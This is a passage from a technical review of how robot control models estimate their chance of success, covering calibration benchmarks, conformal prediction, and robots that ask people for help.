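The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows instructions such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet". Each of its four suites has ten tasks with 50 starting arrangements per task, for 500 attempts. Four models were tested on all four suites, and compressed versions of OpenVLA, which store each weight in 8 or 4 bits, were tested on three, for a total of 22 combinations. The table gives the success rate and ECE for the uncompressed models. LIBERO-10 is the suite with the longest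 tasks.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 83%, 0.088 | 88%, 0.060 | 76%, 0.151 | 53%, 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86%, 0.113 | 94%, 0.046 | 85%, 0.129 | 77%, 0.175 |
| UniVLA | 97%, 0.162 | 96%, 0.082 | 96%, 0.116 | 93%, 0.134 |
| NORA | 89%, 0.099 | 96%, 0.210 | 88%, 0.065 | 67%, 0.184 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, higher success went with lower calibration error. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend, and NORA's calibration error was highest on the suite where it succeeded most often. Zollo and Zemel suggest, but did not test, that the difference comes from how the models represent actions. OpenVLA and MolmoAct learn probabilities for each dimension of a movement directly, whereas UniVLA and NORA use compressed codes that a decoder later turns into movements, so the probability of a code may be less related to the task.

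ECE also doesn't show whether a policy is overconfident or underconfident. NORA succeeded in 96% of its attempts on Object, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of its 0.210 ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, which would lead to unnecessary requests for help. OpenVLA's error on LIBERO-10 is more worrying because the policy fails almost half the time, so overconfidence could account for far more of the error.

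Brier score and NLL improved with success in all four families, but this is partly automatic. A constant answer equal to the success rate *p* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% success and only 0.03 at 97%. In all 22 combinations, the published Brier score for the token probabilities was worse than the score from always answering with the suite's success rate. The comparison favours the constant answer, because choosing it requires knowing the outcomes in advance. Even so, before the first movement these probabilities were a poor substitute for a record of how often the robot succeeds.

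Calibration also depended on how token probabilities were combined. Using the lowest probability instead of the average cut MolmoAct's mean ECE from 0.116 to 0.083 but raised UniVLA's from 0.123 to 0.336.

### Confidence during an attempt

A robot can often gather information safely before committing to an action, for example by holding its gripper above a wine glass. Zollo and Zemel therefore measured calibration at 100 points through each attempt, using full-precision and 8-bit OpenVLA on three task suites. In all six combinations, calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts was also widest around the middle. UniVLA followed a similar pattern.

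The early improvement makes sense, because the camera images show more of how the attempt is going. The later decline occurs because token probabilities measure how strongly the model favours its next action. Suppose the robot knocks a bottle off the table. The probability of finishing the task is now close to zero, but the model may still assign 95% probability to its next movement, such as withdrawing the arm, which may even be the right one. Nothing in the model's training makes its confidence in the next action match its confidence in the task.

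Averaging all the confidence values up to the current point always improved the Brier score but usually worsened the expected calibration error (ECE). The average separated failures from successes more clearly, but it stayed high even in groups of attempts that almost all failed. An engineer could use such a score to rank attempts, but not to estimate their probability of success.

The halfway point is hard to use in practice because Zollo and Zemel located it from each attempt's total length, which a working robot doesn't know until the attempt ends. In LIBERO, a successful attempt also ends when the robot finishes, while a failing one runs until a time limit, so the midpoint of a failure may come later than the end of a success. This may explain some of the separation between successes and failures at the midpoint.

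They also sketched a rule that stops the robot if it is close to an object and the robot's confidence is among the lowest 10% for that stage. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, the rule would have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over. In another, it would have interrupted a grasp that went on to succeed. They present these cases as an illustration, not a tested policy.

### Two inexpensive repairs

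The first fix averages the VLA's confidence over 20 rewordings of each instruction and uses that average as the score. A language model writes the rewordings, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", and the VLA processes the starting image with each one. The robot still acts on the original instruction.

For OpenVLA, this lowered ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. ECE changed little for the other models, which were tested only on Spatial. It fell from 0.162 to 0.157 for UniVLA and from 0.099 to 0.092 for NORA, but rose from 0.113 to 0.114 for MolmoAct, although MolmoAct's NLL improved. Brier scores barely changed, which suggests the method mostly corrects the overall level of confidence and does little to distinguish one attempt from another.

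The rewordings often changed the action. On Spatial, OpenVLA's first movement matched the original in all six motion dimensions only 13% of the time, though the differences were usually small. The average therefore describes a group of similar actions rather than the exact action the robot takes. Huang and colleagues also found the method slow, at 713 milliseconds per estimate compared with 65 for plain token probabilities. Processing the rewordings in parallel would reduce the delay but require more computing hardware.

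The second repair uses recorded outcomes. Platt scaling replaces each confidence *c* with

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

where engineers choose *α* and *β* to minimise the NLL on a set of held-out attempts. In the example with 100 attempts, *α* = 1.47 and *β* = −0.48 would turn 0.9 into 0.7 and leave 0.6 unchanged. As long as *α* is positive, the order of the attempts stays the same, so ordinary Platt scaling repairs calibration without affecting discrimination.

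Zollo and Zemel found that ECE could be twice as high for one dimension of movement as for another. A gripper opens or closes in nearly every demonstration, while a large turn of the wrist may be rare. They therefore gave each dimension its own *α* and *β* before averaging. This consistently beat ordinary Platt scaling with MolmoAct and the three versions of OpenVLA on two suites, by almost 20% in some cases. In each test, they fitted the constants on 100 attempts and measured the error on the other 400, with both sets drawn from the same tasks. A company using this method would have to collect the outcomes of attempts by its own robot, whereas the rewording method needs no such data.

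### Learning confidence from outcomes

A more ambitious approach trains a separate network, *f*, to predict the chance of success from *h*ₜ, everything recorded in the attempt up to moment *t*. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues define a sequential Brier score as the average of (*f*(*h*ₜ) − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The best possible *f* is the true probability of success given *h*ₜ. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, this probability is the value function of a policy that receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Engineers can therefore train *f* with methods for learning value functions.

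The usual way to train such a predictor compares every moment with the final outcome. If a robot carries a cup smoothly for 20 seconds and then drops it, training pushes all 20 seconds of predictions towards failure. Temporal-difference calibration compares each prediction with the next one instead, and uses the outcome only at the end:

loss = Σ_{t<T} ( f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₊₁) )² + ( f(h_T) − Y )²

A temporarily frozen copy of the network supplies *f*(*h*ₜ₊₁), so training moves only the earlier prediction, towards the later one. The drop still affects predictions for earlier moments, but through situations that other attempts, many of them successful, also went through. The estimates therefore depend less on the luck of a single attempt.

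The table shows Brier scores on tasks that were not in the predictors' training data. The predictions in all three columns use only the policy's token probabilities. WidowX and Franka are real robot arms.

| Policy and setting | Average token probability | Trained on final outcome | Temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.364 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.532 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
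| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.218 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.282 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

Training on outcomes accounts for most of the improvement in simulation, and the temporal-difference method improves results further in every row. The Franka result is modest in absolute terms. The Franka recordings contain equal numbers of successes and failures, so always reporting 50% would score 0.25.

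Discrimination between successes and failures improved less evenly. On unfamiliar tasks, simple averages and maxima of the token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.63. This fits the earlier SAFE paper's conclusion that these probabilities are not enough to predict success. With temporal-difference training, AUROC ranged from 0.57 on Franka to 0.83 for π0-FAST in simulation. On WidowX it reached 0.73, but one version of the SAFE failure detector, which uses the policy's internal features instead, reached 0.83.

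The learned predictors also don't transfer well to other robots. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues moved one from LIBERO to the WidowX arm, its AUROC fell to 0.54 and its Brier score rose to 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting a 50% chance of success. A predictor for a new robot would need training on that robot's own recorded successes and failures.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) retrained OpenVLA so that its token probabilities would be higher in successful attempts than in failed ones at a similar stage. On 100 held-out starting arrangements from LIBERO-10, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.73. The average success rate fell from 58% to 55%, possibly because changing the probabilities also changed which actions the policy chose. A simple linear predictor attached to the unmodified policy reached an AUROC of 0.64 without affecting the policy's behaviour. The difference between the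 two methods was not statistically clear, so the separate predictor looks like the safer choice.

### Asking for confidence in words

Some agents run on commercial language models that don't reveal their internal probabilities. Researchers can instead ask the model to state its confidence, a method called confidence elicitation. In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in the video game Minecraft, with 30 tasks that ranged from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. They tested agents controlled by OpenAI's general model GPT-4V and by two models adapted to Minecraft, MineLLM and STEVE. The agent stated its confidence in what it perceived and in what it planned to do.

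When simply asked for a confidence level, GPT-4V had an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.69. Asking it to first reason step by step improved these to 0.16 and 0.83, and asking it to plan before solving the task gave 0.15 and 0.82. The same prompts helped the other models less reliably. Step-by-step reasoning lowered MineLLM's ECE from 0.49 to 0.34, but its AUROC reached only 0.64. Yu and colleagues suspect that adapting these models to Minecraft damaged their general use of language.

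Another prompt asked for several possible interpretations or plans, each with a probability. This improved on the plain question, but GPT-4V's AUROC rose only to 0.73. Having the agent sample several possible actions before stating its confidence usually helped more. Asking it to imagine hypothetical changes to the scene sometimes made results worse, and it worsened STEVE's calibration under every prompt.

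The experiment is small, with five episodes per task, and a game agent doesn't face physical failures such as a slipping gripper. The method is also hard to apply to VLAs because, as Zollo and Zemel point out, current ones can't dependably answer questions about their own actions. It is better suited to a language model that plans a robot's tasks than to the policy that moves the arm.

### When conditions change

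All of these methods compare confidence with outcomes under particular conditions, and calibration may not hold when those conditions change. In the classic study of this problem, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on 80 kinds of distortion (16 effects, such as blur, at five strengths each). One method they tested, temperature scaling, is a close relative of Platt scaling that divides a network's raw outputs by a single constant before converting them to probabilities. It gave a low ECE on undistorted images, but the ECE rose considerably as the distortions grew stronger.

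Ensembles stayed the best calibrated under strong distortion, although their calibration got worse too. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not give the same benefit, so the advantage didn't come simply from having more weights. Most methods also made confident predictions on images from classes they had not learned.

Newer models still have this problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that rescaling worked well for recent image models under mild distortion, but could leave them worse calibrated than no rescaling under severe distortion. The recent models still tended to have lower errors than older ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed one model's ECE on cloudy images (0.400 before, 0.403 after). This is expected, because a constant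 fitted on clear images contains no information about cloud.

*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) is closer to robotics. It covers seven networks that turn camera images into a three-dimensional map, like the one a rover needs, and give every pixel a confidence. Mapping software often uses this confidence to discard or weight points. For a pixel with position error *e*, training minimises *Ce* − *α* ln *C*, where *C* is the confidence and *α* is a constant. This loss is smallest when *C* = *α*/*e*, so *α*/*C* can serve as the predicted error.

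Across 13 datasets, the predicted errors ranked the real ones reasonably well, with a median correlation of 0.43 within an image. But the predictions were almost always too small, and in the median case the average real error was about 2.4 times the predicted one. The underestimation was worse where confidence was higher. For a model called MASt3R, the factor was about 2 in the least confident pixels and 15 in the most confident ones. Intervals that should have contained the true position for 90% of pixels contained it for only 57%.

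Longer training would not have fixed this. When Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence output for one of the models until it reached the optimum, it was calibrated on the training images and overconfident on others. They then tried a correction with two constants, *b* and *c*, for each combination of model and dataset:

corrected error = e^c · (predicted error)^b

When the constants were fitted on half of a dataset's scenes and tested on the other half, the typical factor fell from 2.4 to 1.11, the extra overconfidence in confident pixels largely disappeared, and the 90% intervals covered 90.5% of pixels. Constants taken only from the other 12 datasets still reduced the factor to 1.35. The ranking of errors stayed the same.

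The correction worked for datasets as a whole but not for individual scenes. In two thirds of the held-out scenes, coverage still missed its target by more than five percentage points. Adjusting each scene with its own true measurements put about 87% of scenes within that margin, but a robot that had those measurements wouldn't need the map. Intervals that are correct on average over many valleys may still be far too narrow in the valley a rover is driving through.

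Evidence about calibration under changed conditions is more limited for VLAs. Huang and colleagues tested their method on versions of LIBERO with altered objects, layouts, cameras and lighting, and ECE stayed between 0.02 and 0.04. However, they refitted the Platt scaling on labelled attempts from each altered suite. The result shows that engineers can restore calibration by refitting on outcomes from the new conditions, but not that calibration would hold without refitting.

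### Why most of the evidence comes from simulation

The 22 combinations in the study by Zollo and Zemel took 11,000 attempts. A simulator can run these unattended and return every object to its exact starting position. On real hardware, somebody would have to reset the scene each time, which Zollo and Zemel judged prohibitive. But simulation leaves out sensor noise, delays, worn motors and broken parts, all of which could make a policy fail without changing its confidence.

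This many attempts are needed because chance alone produces a calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated robot succeeds 80% of the time, and a researcher sorts 50 attempts into ten bins of five. The success rate in a bin will usually differ from 80%, and the plain formula gives an expected ECE of about 0.13. Reducing that to 0.02 takes roughly 250 attempts per bin, or 2,500 in all. At two minutes per attempt, including the reset, testing one policy on one set of tasks would take more than 80 hours. In the LIBERO study, with 500 attempts, 12 bins and a success rate of 88%, chance would produce an ECE of about 0.04, so OpenVLA's 0.036 on Object after the rewordings was about as low as that test could measure.

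A small real-robot trial by Huang and colleagues gives only weak support for their conclusion that the confidence score remains informative on physical hardware. A Franka arm made 151 attempts at three tasks: placing a cup on a table, putting a toy duck in a cooker and folding a towel. The average ECE was 0.104. The arm folded the towel in 24 of 48 attempts, so a constant answer of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25, which is better (lower) than the 0.271 their method scored. On the other two tasks, always giving the observed success rate would also have scored slightly better than their method.

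A convincing study would fix the policy, record its confidence before each outcome, and run thousands of attempts across different days, objects and lighting. It would fit any rescaling on one part of the data and test it on conditions absent from that part. It would also report AUROC and compare the Brier score with that of a constant prediction. It would need many failures, which are rare for a good policy and can cause damage. Godwin suggests using recordings of supervised attempts and simulated failures checked against real ones. That would lower the risk, but the resulting data would contain failures in different proportions from ordinary use, so a score calibrated on it would need correcting before anyone relied on its percentages.

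## Acting on uncertainty: cautious planning and asking for help

A robot can use an estimate of its own uncertainty to choose a more cautious action, or it can stop and ask a person.

### From many maps to one route

For a robot with separate perception and planning software, Senanayake describes a simple procedure. The robot draws samples from its perception output, runs each one through the planner and collects the results. If 80 of 100 sampled maps lead the planner to turn left and 20 lead it to turn right, the robot has a distribution of decisions. Senanayake also writes the combined output as an average,

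y = ∫ p(z) f(z) dz

where *z* is a possible state of the world, *p*(*z*) is its probability and *f*(*z*) is the planner's output. The average makes sense if *f* gives a cost. If *f* gives a steering angle, averaging "left of the boulder" with "right of the boulder" can send the rover straight into it. It is safer to cost each route on every sampled map, as in the rover example, and compare the resulting distributions.

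Some perception methods give an interval instead of samples. Senanayake suggests running the two endpoints through the planner to find the limits of the decision, but this can fail too. If a pedestrian may be anywhere from two metres left of a car's path to two metres right of it, testing only the endpoints misses the dangerous positions between them.

Once each route has a distribution of possible energy use, the planner needs a way to rank them. Suppose route A always uses 10 units of energy. Route B uses 5 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 it crosses a hidden pit and uses 60. On average B uses 7.75, so a company with thousands of replaceable delivery robots might reasonably choose it. The operators of a single Mars rover would probably care more about the bad outcomes.

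Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction *α* of outcomes. Senanayake lists it among the tools for handling risk in robot control and motion planning. The worst tenth of B's outcomes consists of the 5% that cost 60 and another 5% that cost 5, so

CVaR = (0.05 × 60 + 0.05 × 5) / 0.10 = 32.5

| Outcomes averaged | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 7.75 |
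| Worst half | 10 | 10.5 |
| Worst tenth | 10 | 32.5 |
| Worst twentieth | 10 | 60 |

Route B has the lower average cost only if the average covers more than the worst 55% of outcomes. A related measure, value at risk, is the cost that a route stays within a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. At 90%, B's value at risk is 5, which does not reflect the pit.

CVaR makes the planner cautious about the bad outcomes its map predicts, but it can't correct errors in the map's probabilities. A planner that averages the worst tenth of outcomes rejects B when the pit's probability is above 0.9%, while one that averages all outcomes rejects it only above 9.1%. If an overconfident map gives the pit a probability of 0.5% when it is really 5%, both planners choose B. Rare outcomes also take many samples to find. If the pit's probability is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 sampled maps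 contains it, and it takes 90 samples to reduce that chance to 1%.

### Avoiding what the world model can't predict

A robot arm changes the scene it is working in, so it has to predict the consequences of its actions as well as map its surroundings. A world model is a network that takes the current camera images and a proposed action and predicts a compressed description of what comes next. Its training data rarely covers every kind of accident, and outside that data its predictions can be plausible but wrong.

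*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a simple example. A simulated car has to avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the world model predicts what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted car jumps to a safe position outside it. A planner relying on that prediction would treat the route as safe.

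Their system, UNISafe, treats an unreliable prediction as a kind of failure. An ensemble of small networks predicts the next state, and the system measures their disagreement, *u*, for each combination of state and action. Checking only whether the predicted state looks unusual would not work, because the car's false position looks quite ordinary. The system then computes a safety margin,

m = min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

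where *ℓ*(*z*) is negative if state *z* is a known kind of failure, *ε* is the highest disagreement the system tolerates and *κ* is a scaling constant. The margin is negative if the robot has failed in a familiar way or if the prediction is too uncertain to use.

UNISafe also has to look ahead, because a robot can be in a safe state with no safe way out. It learns a value *V* that expresses how close the robot will come to failure even if it takes the best available actions from now on:

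V(z) = (1 − γ) m + γ min( m, max_a V(z′) )

Here *z′* is the predicted state after action *a*, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives less weight to the distant future. The robot follows its usual policy if the proposed action leads to a state with *V* safely above zero. Otherwise, a fallback policy picks the action that leads to the highest *V*.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on three camera-based tasks in simulation and on a Franka arm. In one task, a person steering the arm by remote control had to remove blocks from a Jenga tower without toppling it. They report that the filter prevented failures even when the world model's training data had limited coverage, and guided the robot back towards familiar states.

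The statistical guarantee behind the threshold *ε* covers only false alarms. Seo and colleagues set *ε* using held-out recordings of familiar events, so that at least a chosen share of such events falls below it. They had no labelled unfamiliar events to calibrate with, so the guarantee does not limit how often an unfamiliar event also falls below the threshold. The approach also treats harmless novelty as a hazard, so a robot with little training data may refuse many safe actions.

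### A threshold with a known error rate

Seo and colleagues chose their threshold by conformal prediction, a method that works with almost any score. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, engineers set aside *n* labelled cases that the model did not train on. They give each case a score that is high when the model considered the correct answer unlikely, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to that answer. They then sort the scores and take as the threshold the one in position

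⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where *α* is the error rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 cases and *α* = 0.1, the formula gives 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. For a new case, the robot keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. The method guarantees that

P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

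If the new case is of the same kind as the 100 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 91 with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model needs larger sets to get the same coverage. Setting a threshold requires at least nine held-out cases for *α* = 0.1 and at least 99 for *α* = 0.01.

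"Of the same kind" means exchangeable, so the held-out cases and the new one must be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but cases from a new environment generally don't. Suppose engineers calibrate a robot in bright kitchens and a customer uses it in a dim one, where the model gives the correct answer a probability below 0.2 in 30% of cases. Coverage is then 70%, and nothing in the robot's output shows the change.

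Even if the environment does not change, the guarantee holds only on average. A robot with 95% coverage in tidy kitchens and 70% in cluttered ones has 90% coverage overall if four fifths of the kitchens are tidy.

A robot's own actions also break exchangeability. If an arm pushes a cup to the edge of the table, every later image in that attempt shows a cup at the edge, so the steps of an attempt are not interchangeable. If the robot behaved differently during calibration, it can also reach scenes that never came up then. The usual fix is to treat each whole attempt as one case. This handles the dependence between steps, but new attempts must still resemble the calibration attempts.

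### KnowNo: asking when more than one plan survives

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose someone tells its system, KnowNo, to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each letter. KnowNo compares letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends on its length, which would bias the comparison.

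If the plastic bowl scores 0.6, the metal bowl scores 0.3 and the minimum is 0.2, the robot keeps both plans and asks which bowl the person meant. If only one plan meets the minimum, the robot carries it out.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences of steps. A sequence's score depends on the lowest probability the model gave the correct plan at any step, so the guarantee covers the entire task. If each step were calibrated separately to 90% coverage, all three steps of a three-step task would be covered only 73% of the time, assuming independent errors. Labeling the 400 examples in a calibration set took about four hours for multi-step tasks and an hour and a half for single-step ones.

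The table gives results for two tests on real robots. In the first, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. In the second, a mobile robot moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The simple threshold adds plans in order of probability until their combined probability passes a fixed level, which Ren and colleagues adjusted to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

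| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, simple threshold | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simple threshold | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo nearly doubled the completion rate on the sorting task, but a person had to answer a question in 92% of the trials. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that a robot's success can rise simply because it delegates more actions to an expert. Comparing methods is therefore informative when their success rates are equal. On the sorting task, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and the simple threshold at 72%, a moderate reduction.

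In the kitchen, the robot had the correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can carry out the plan, that the text given to the language model mentions every relevant object, and that the person answers correctly.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, planning success stayed at 87%, but the share of trials in which the robot asked for help rose to 86%.

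### Deciding when a VLA should ask

KnowNo chooses among a few written plans, but a VLA's errors often build up over many movements, as when a gripper drifts away from a cup. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trains a small network to decide at every step whether the VLA π0-FAST should ask for help. The network takes four uncertainty measures for each token, including entropy and the probability of the chosen token. It processes these as a sequence, so it can learn patterns that an average would hide.

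Karli and colleagues tried two kinds of training labels. For the first, an annotator marked each step where the robot's action did not advance the task, a judgement the researchers admit is subjective. The second recorded only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

They recorded 160 attempts by a robot arm in a toy kitchen under familiar conditions, and 469 with objects moved, turned or replaced by unfamiliar ones. The table compares the version trained on step labels with a conformal threshold on entropy that was calibrated to catch at least 80% of the steps that needed help. "Caught" is the share of those steps at which the method asked for help, and "justified" is the share of its requests that were needed.

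| Conditions | INSIGHT: caught | INSIGHT: justified | Conformal: caught | Conformal: justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 78% | 80% | 82% | 32% |
| Changed | 43% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| Both, with both in the training data | 70% | 78% | 80% | 43% |

As conformal theory predicts, the threshold meets its 80% target in familiar conditions, misses it when the objects change, and meets it again when the calibration data includes the changed scenes. But about two thirds of the help requests it triggered in familiar conditions were unnecessary, because entropy poorly predicts which steps need help.

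INSIGHT triggers far fewer needless requests for help. In the changed scenes, however, it missed more than half of the steps that needed help, so it is the better choice there only if avoiding interruptions matters more than catching failures.

The choice of labels involves a similar compromise. In a test of timing, the version trained on step labels asked for help 0.7 times per successful attempt and 7.1 times per failed one, while the version trained on outcomes asked 0.1 and 1.6 times. In failed attempts, the first request came at step 5.6 on average with step labels and step 7.9 with outcome labels. These experiments measured when the robot would ask for help, but not how often that help would have rescued the task.

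### Choosing between acting, asking and learning

A person can clarify an ambiguous instruction in a sentence, but if the robot lacks the skill to carry it out, someone has to show it what to do. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) introduces uncertainty-aware policy steering, a system that distinguishes these cases.

The robot's policy first proposes ten action sequences. A world model predicts the images each would produce, and a vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, for example that the robot puts the cup in the left bin. A second vision-language model then assigns probabilities to the different outcomes according to how well they fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction determines which options survive:

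- If one action survives, the robot carries it out.
- If several options survive, the robot asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" survives, the robot asks a person to take over by remote control. The recorded corrections train a small network that adjusts the policy's future actions.

KnowNo guarantees that the set contains at least one acceptable plan. Yuan and colleagues wanted it to contain all of them, so that a robot told to "move the cup to a bin" would ask which bin instead of guessing. They based the score on the lowest probability among the correct answers, whereas KnowNo uses the highest.

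They also changed how the model arrives at its probabilities. If all ten proposed actions put a block in the right-hand hole, a model asked directly tends to approve them, even when the instruction was to use the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. Yuan and colleagues have the model list the possible intentions first, and then combine them:

P(y | L) = Σ_θ P(y | θ) P(θ | L)

where *L* is the instruction, *θ* is a possible intention and *y* is one of the options. A left-handed user is now one of the possibilities, and under that intention the correct option is "none of the above".

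In one test, a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. The test used 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions, with a coverage target of 85%. Forewarn, an earlier system, selects among proposed actions without calibrated uncertainty.

| Method | Success, clear | Success, ambiguous | Failed action chosen, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | – |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% | 40% |
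| Policy steering with questions | 85% | 65% | 10% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Calibration made little difference for clear instructions. For ambiguous ones, the robot chose an action that failed in 40% of trials without calibration and 10% with it. After learning, this rose to 20% because the robot attempted, and sometimes failed, tasks that it had previously passed to a person. This increase is only two trials, but it shows that a robot that asks for help less often can make more mistakes even as its success rate improves.

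Yuan and colleagues also measured how much of each attempt needed human intervention. On the cup task, the figure was 6% for their system, 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever an ensemble of policies disagreed. On a block-insertion task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Some of the gap between their system and the ensemble is to be expected, because policies can disagree about movements that would all work. But each question counts as a single time step, however long the person takes to read and answer it, so the measure understates the human effort.

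The method assumes that the world model's predictions and the written descriptions are always correct. Results fell below the target in block insertion and in simulation, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the world model's difficulty with precise contact. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so these experiments don't show how well the guarantee would hold in a different home.

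### The Munich robot that stops and waits

*“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (November 2026), a press release from the Technische Universität München, describes a VLA-controlled robot that stops when it is unsure and waits for a person. The researchers then demonstrate the unfamiliar movement and retrain the model on it. Ralf Römer, who leads the work with Angela Schoellig, says this can reduce the training required by up to 20%.

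The uncertainty method appears to be the one that Römer and colleagues published earlier in the year. It applies to policies that refine random noise into a movement, where a network gives the direction *v* of each step. Römer and colleagues fine-tune the same pre-trained model twice, with the data in a different order each time, and compare the directions the two copies give:

score = average over s of [ s / (1 − s) ] · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

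Here *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) to just below 1 (an almost finished movement), so disagreement late in the process raises the score more. The formula comes from an exact expression for how much two action distributions differ. If both copies have learned the same two routes past a mug, their directions agree and the score stays low, which avoids the problem with repeated sampling.

To decide which demonstrations to request, the method computes this score for a pool of starting scenes. It picks tasks at random, favouring those with higher average uncertainty, and takes the most uncertain scene within each chosen task. Always taking the most uncertain scene overall could use up all the requests on a few odd cases. Training mixes the new demonstrations with old ones so that the model doesn't forget earlier skills.

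Römer and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with three tasks: putting a bowl on a plate, stacking bowls, and placing a Lego brick in a drawer. After 150 demonstrations, their method averaged 47% success, compared with 39% for the best alternative way of choosing demonstrations. These figures include credit for partly finished tasks. The alternatives needed at least 30 more demonstrations to reach the same success rates, if they reached them at all. Thirty is a fifth of 150, which would fit the figure in the press release.

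In simulation, the method beat the strongest alternative by 1.9 to 5.1 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from how it chose tasks. Success fell by 11.1 points when it chose tasks uniformly at random, but only 3.4 points when it chose the starting scenes at random.

These experiments are good evidence that uncertainty can identify useful training data. They don't test the full cycle described in the press release, because the method chose scenes from a pool before the robot moved, not from places where a working robot had stopped. Römer and colleagues also acknowledge that a score based on the first image can miss scenes that look simple but are hard to handle, for example because of complicated contact between objects.

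According to the release, the robot also learns new skills without forgetting old ones. This resembles *CLARE* (2026), from the same university, which stores new skills in adapters (small networks attached to the main model). *CLARE* adds an adapter only when a new task looks different enough from earlier ones, and later selects the right adapters without being told the task. *RECALL* (2026) proposes a similar cycle in which INSIGHT's requests for help determine where people should record new demonstrations.

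### What asking for help costs

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes. If *p* is the probability of failure, *L* is the loss from a failure and *c* is the cost of asking, and if the person's answer would prevent the failure, the robot should ask when

p · L > c

Suppose a question takes two minutes of somebody's time and a broken cup takes 20 minutes to clear up. The robot should ask when the probability of breaking the cup is above 10%. For a metal bowl in a microwave, the threshold might be well below 1%. Conformal prediction with a fixed error rate doesn't make this distinction, so a robot could meet an 85% target while making most of its errors on the dangerous tasks.

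When a robot rarely fails, most of its alarms can be false. In tests by Römer and colleagues, the uncertainty score wrongly flagged 19% of successful attempts. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, which means it flagged about 63% of failures. Suppose a robot makes 200 attempts a day and succeeds in 95% of them. At those rates, it would stop needlessly about 36 times a day and catch about six of its ten failures. Raising the threshold could reduce the needless stops, but the robot would also miss more failures.

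People who answer many questions may start approving the robot's suggestions without checking them. KnowNo's guarantee depends on correct answers, so careless approvals would undermine it. In the kitchen test, where the robot asked for help in 67% of trials, a person who answered wrongly 5% of the time would lower planning success by about three percentage points.

Slow answers are a separate problem, and KnowNo's help rates don't capture it because they count requests, not minutes. A delay matters little if the robot is asking about a cup on a table. In a busy corridor, the scene may change before the answer arrives, and the options the robot offered may no longer make sense. The robot then has to look again and recompute them, and may have to ask another question. At higher speeds, waiting is impossible. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers about 83 metres in the five seconds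 a person might need to understand the question.

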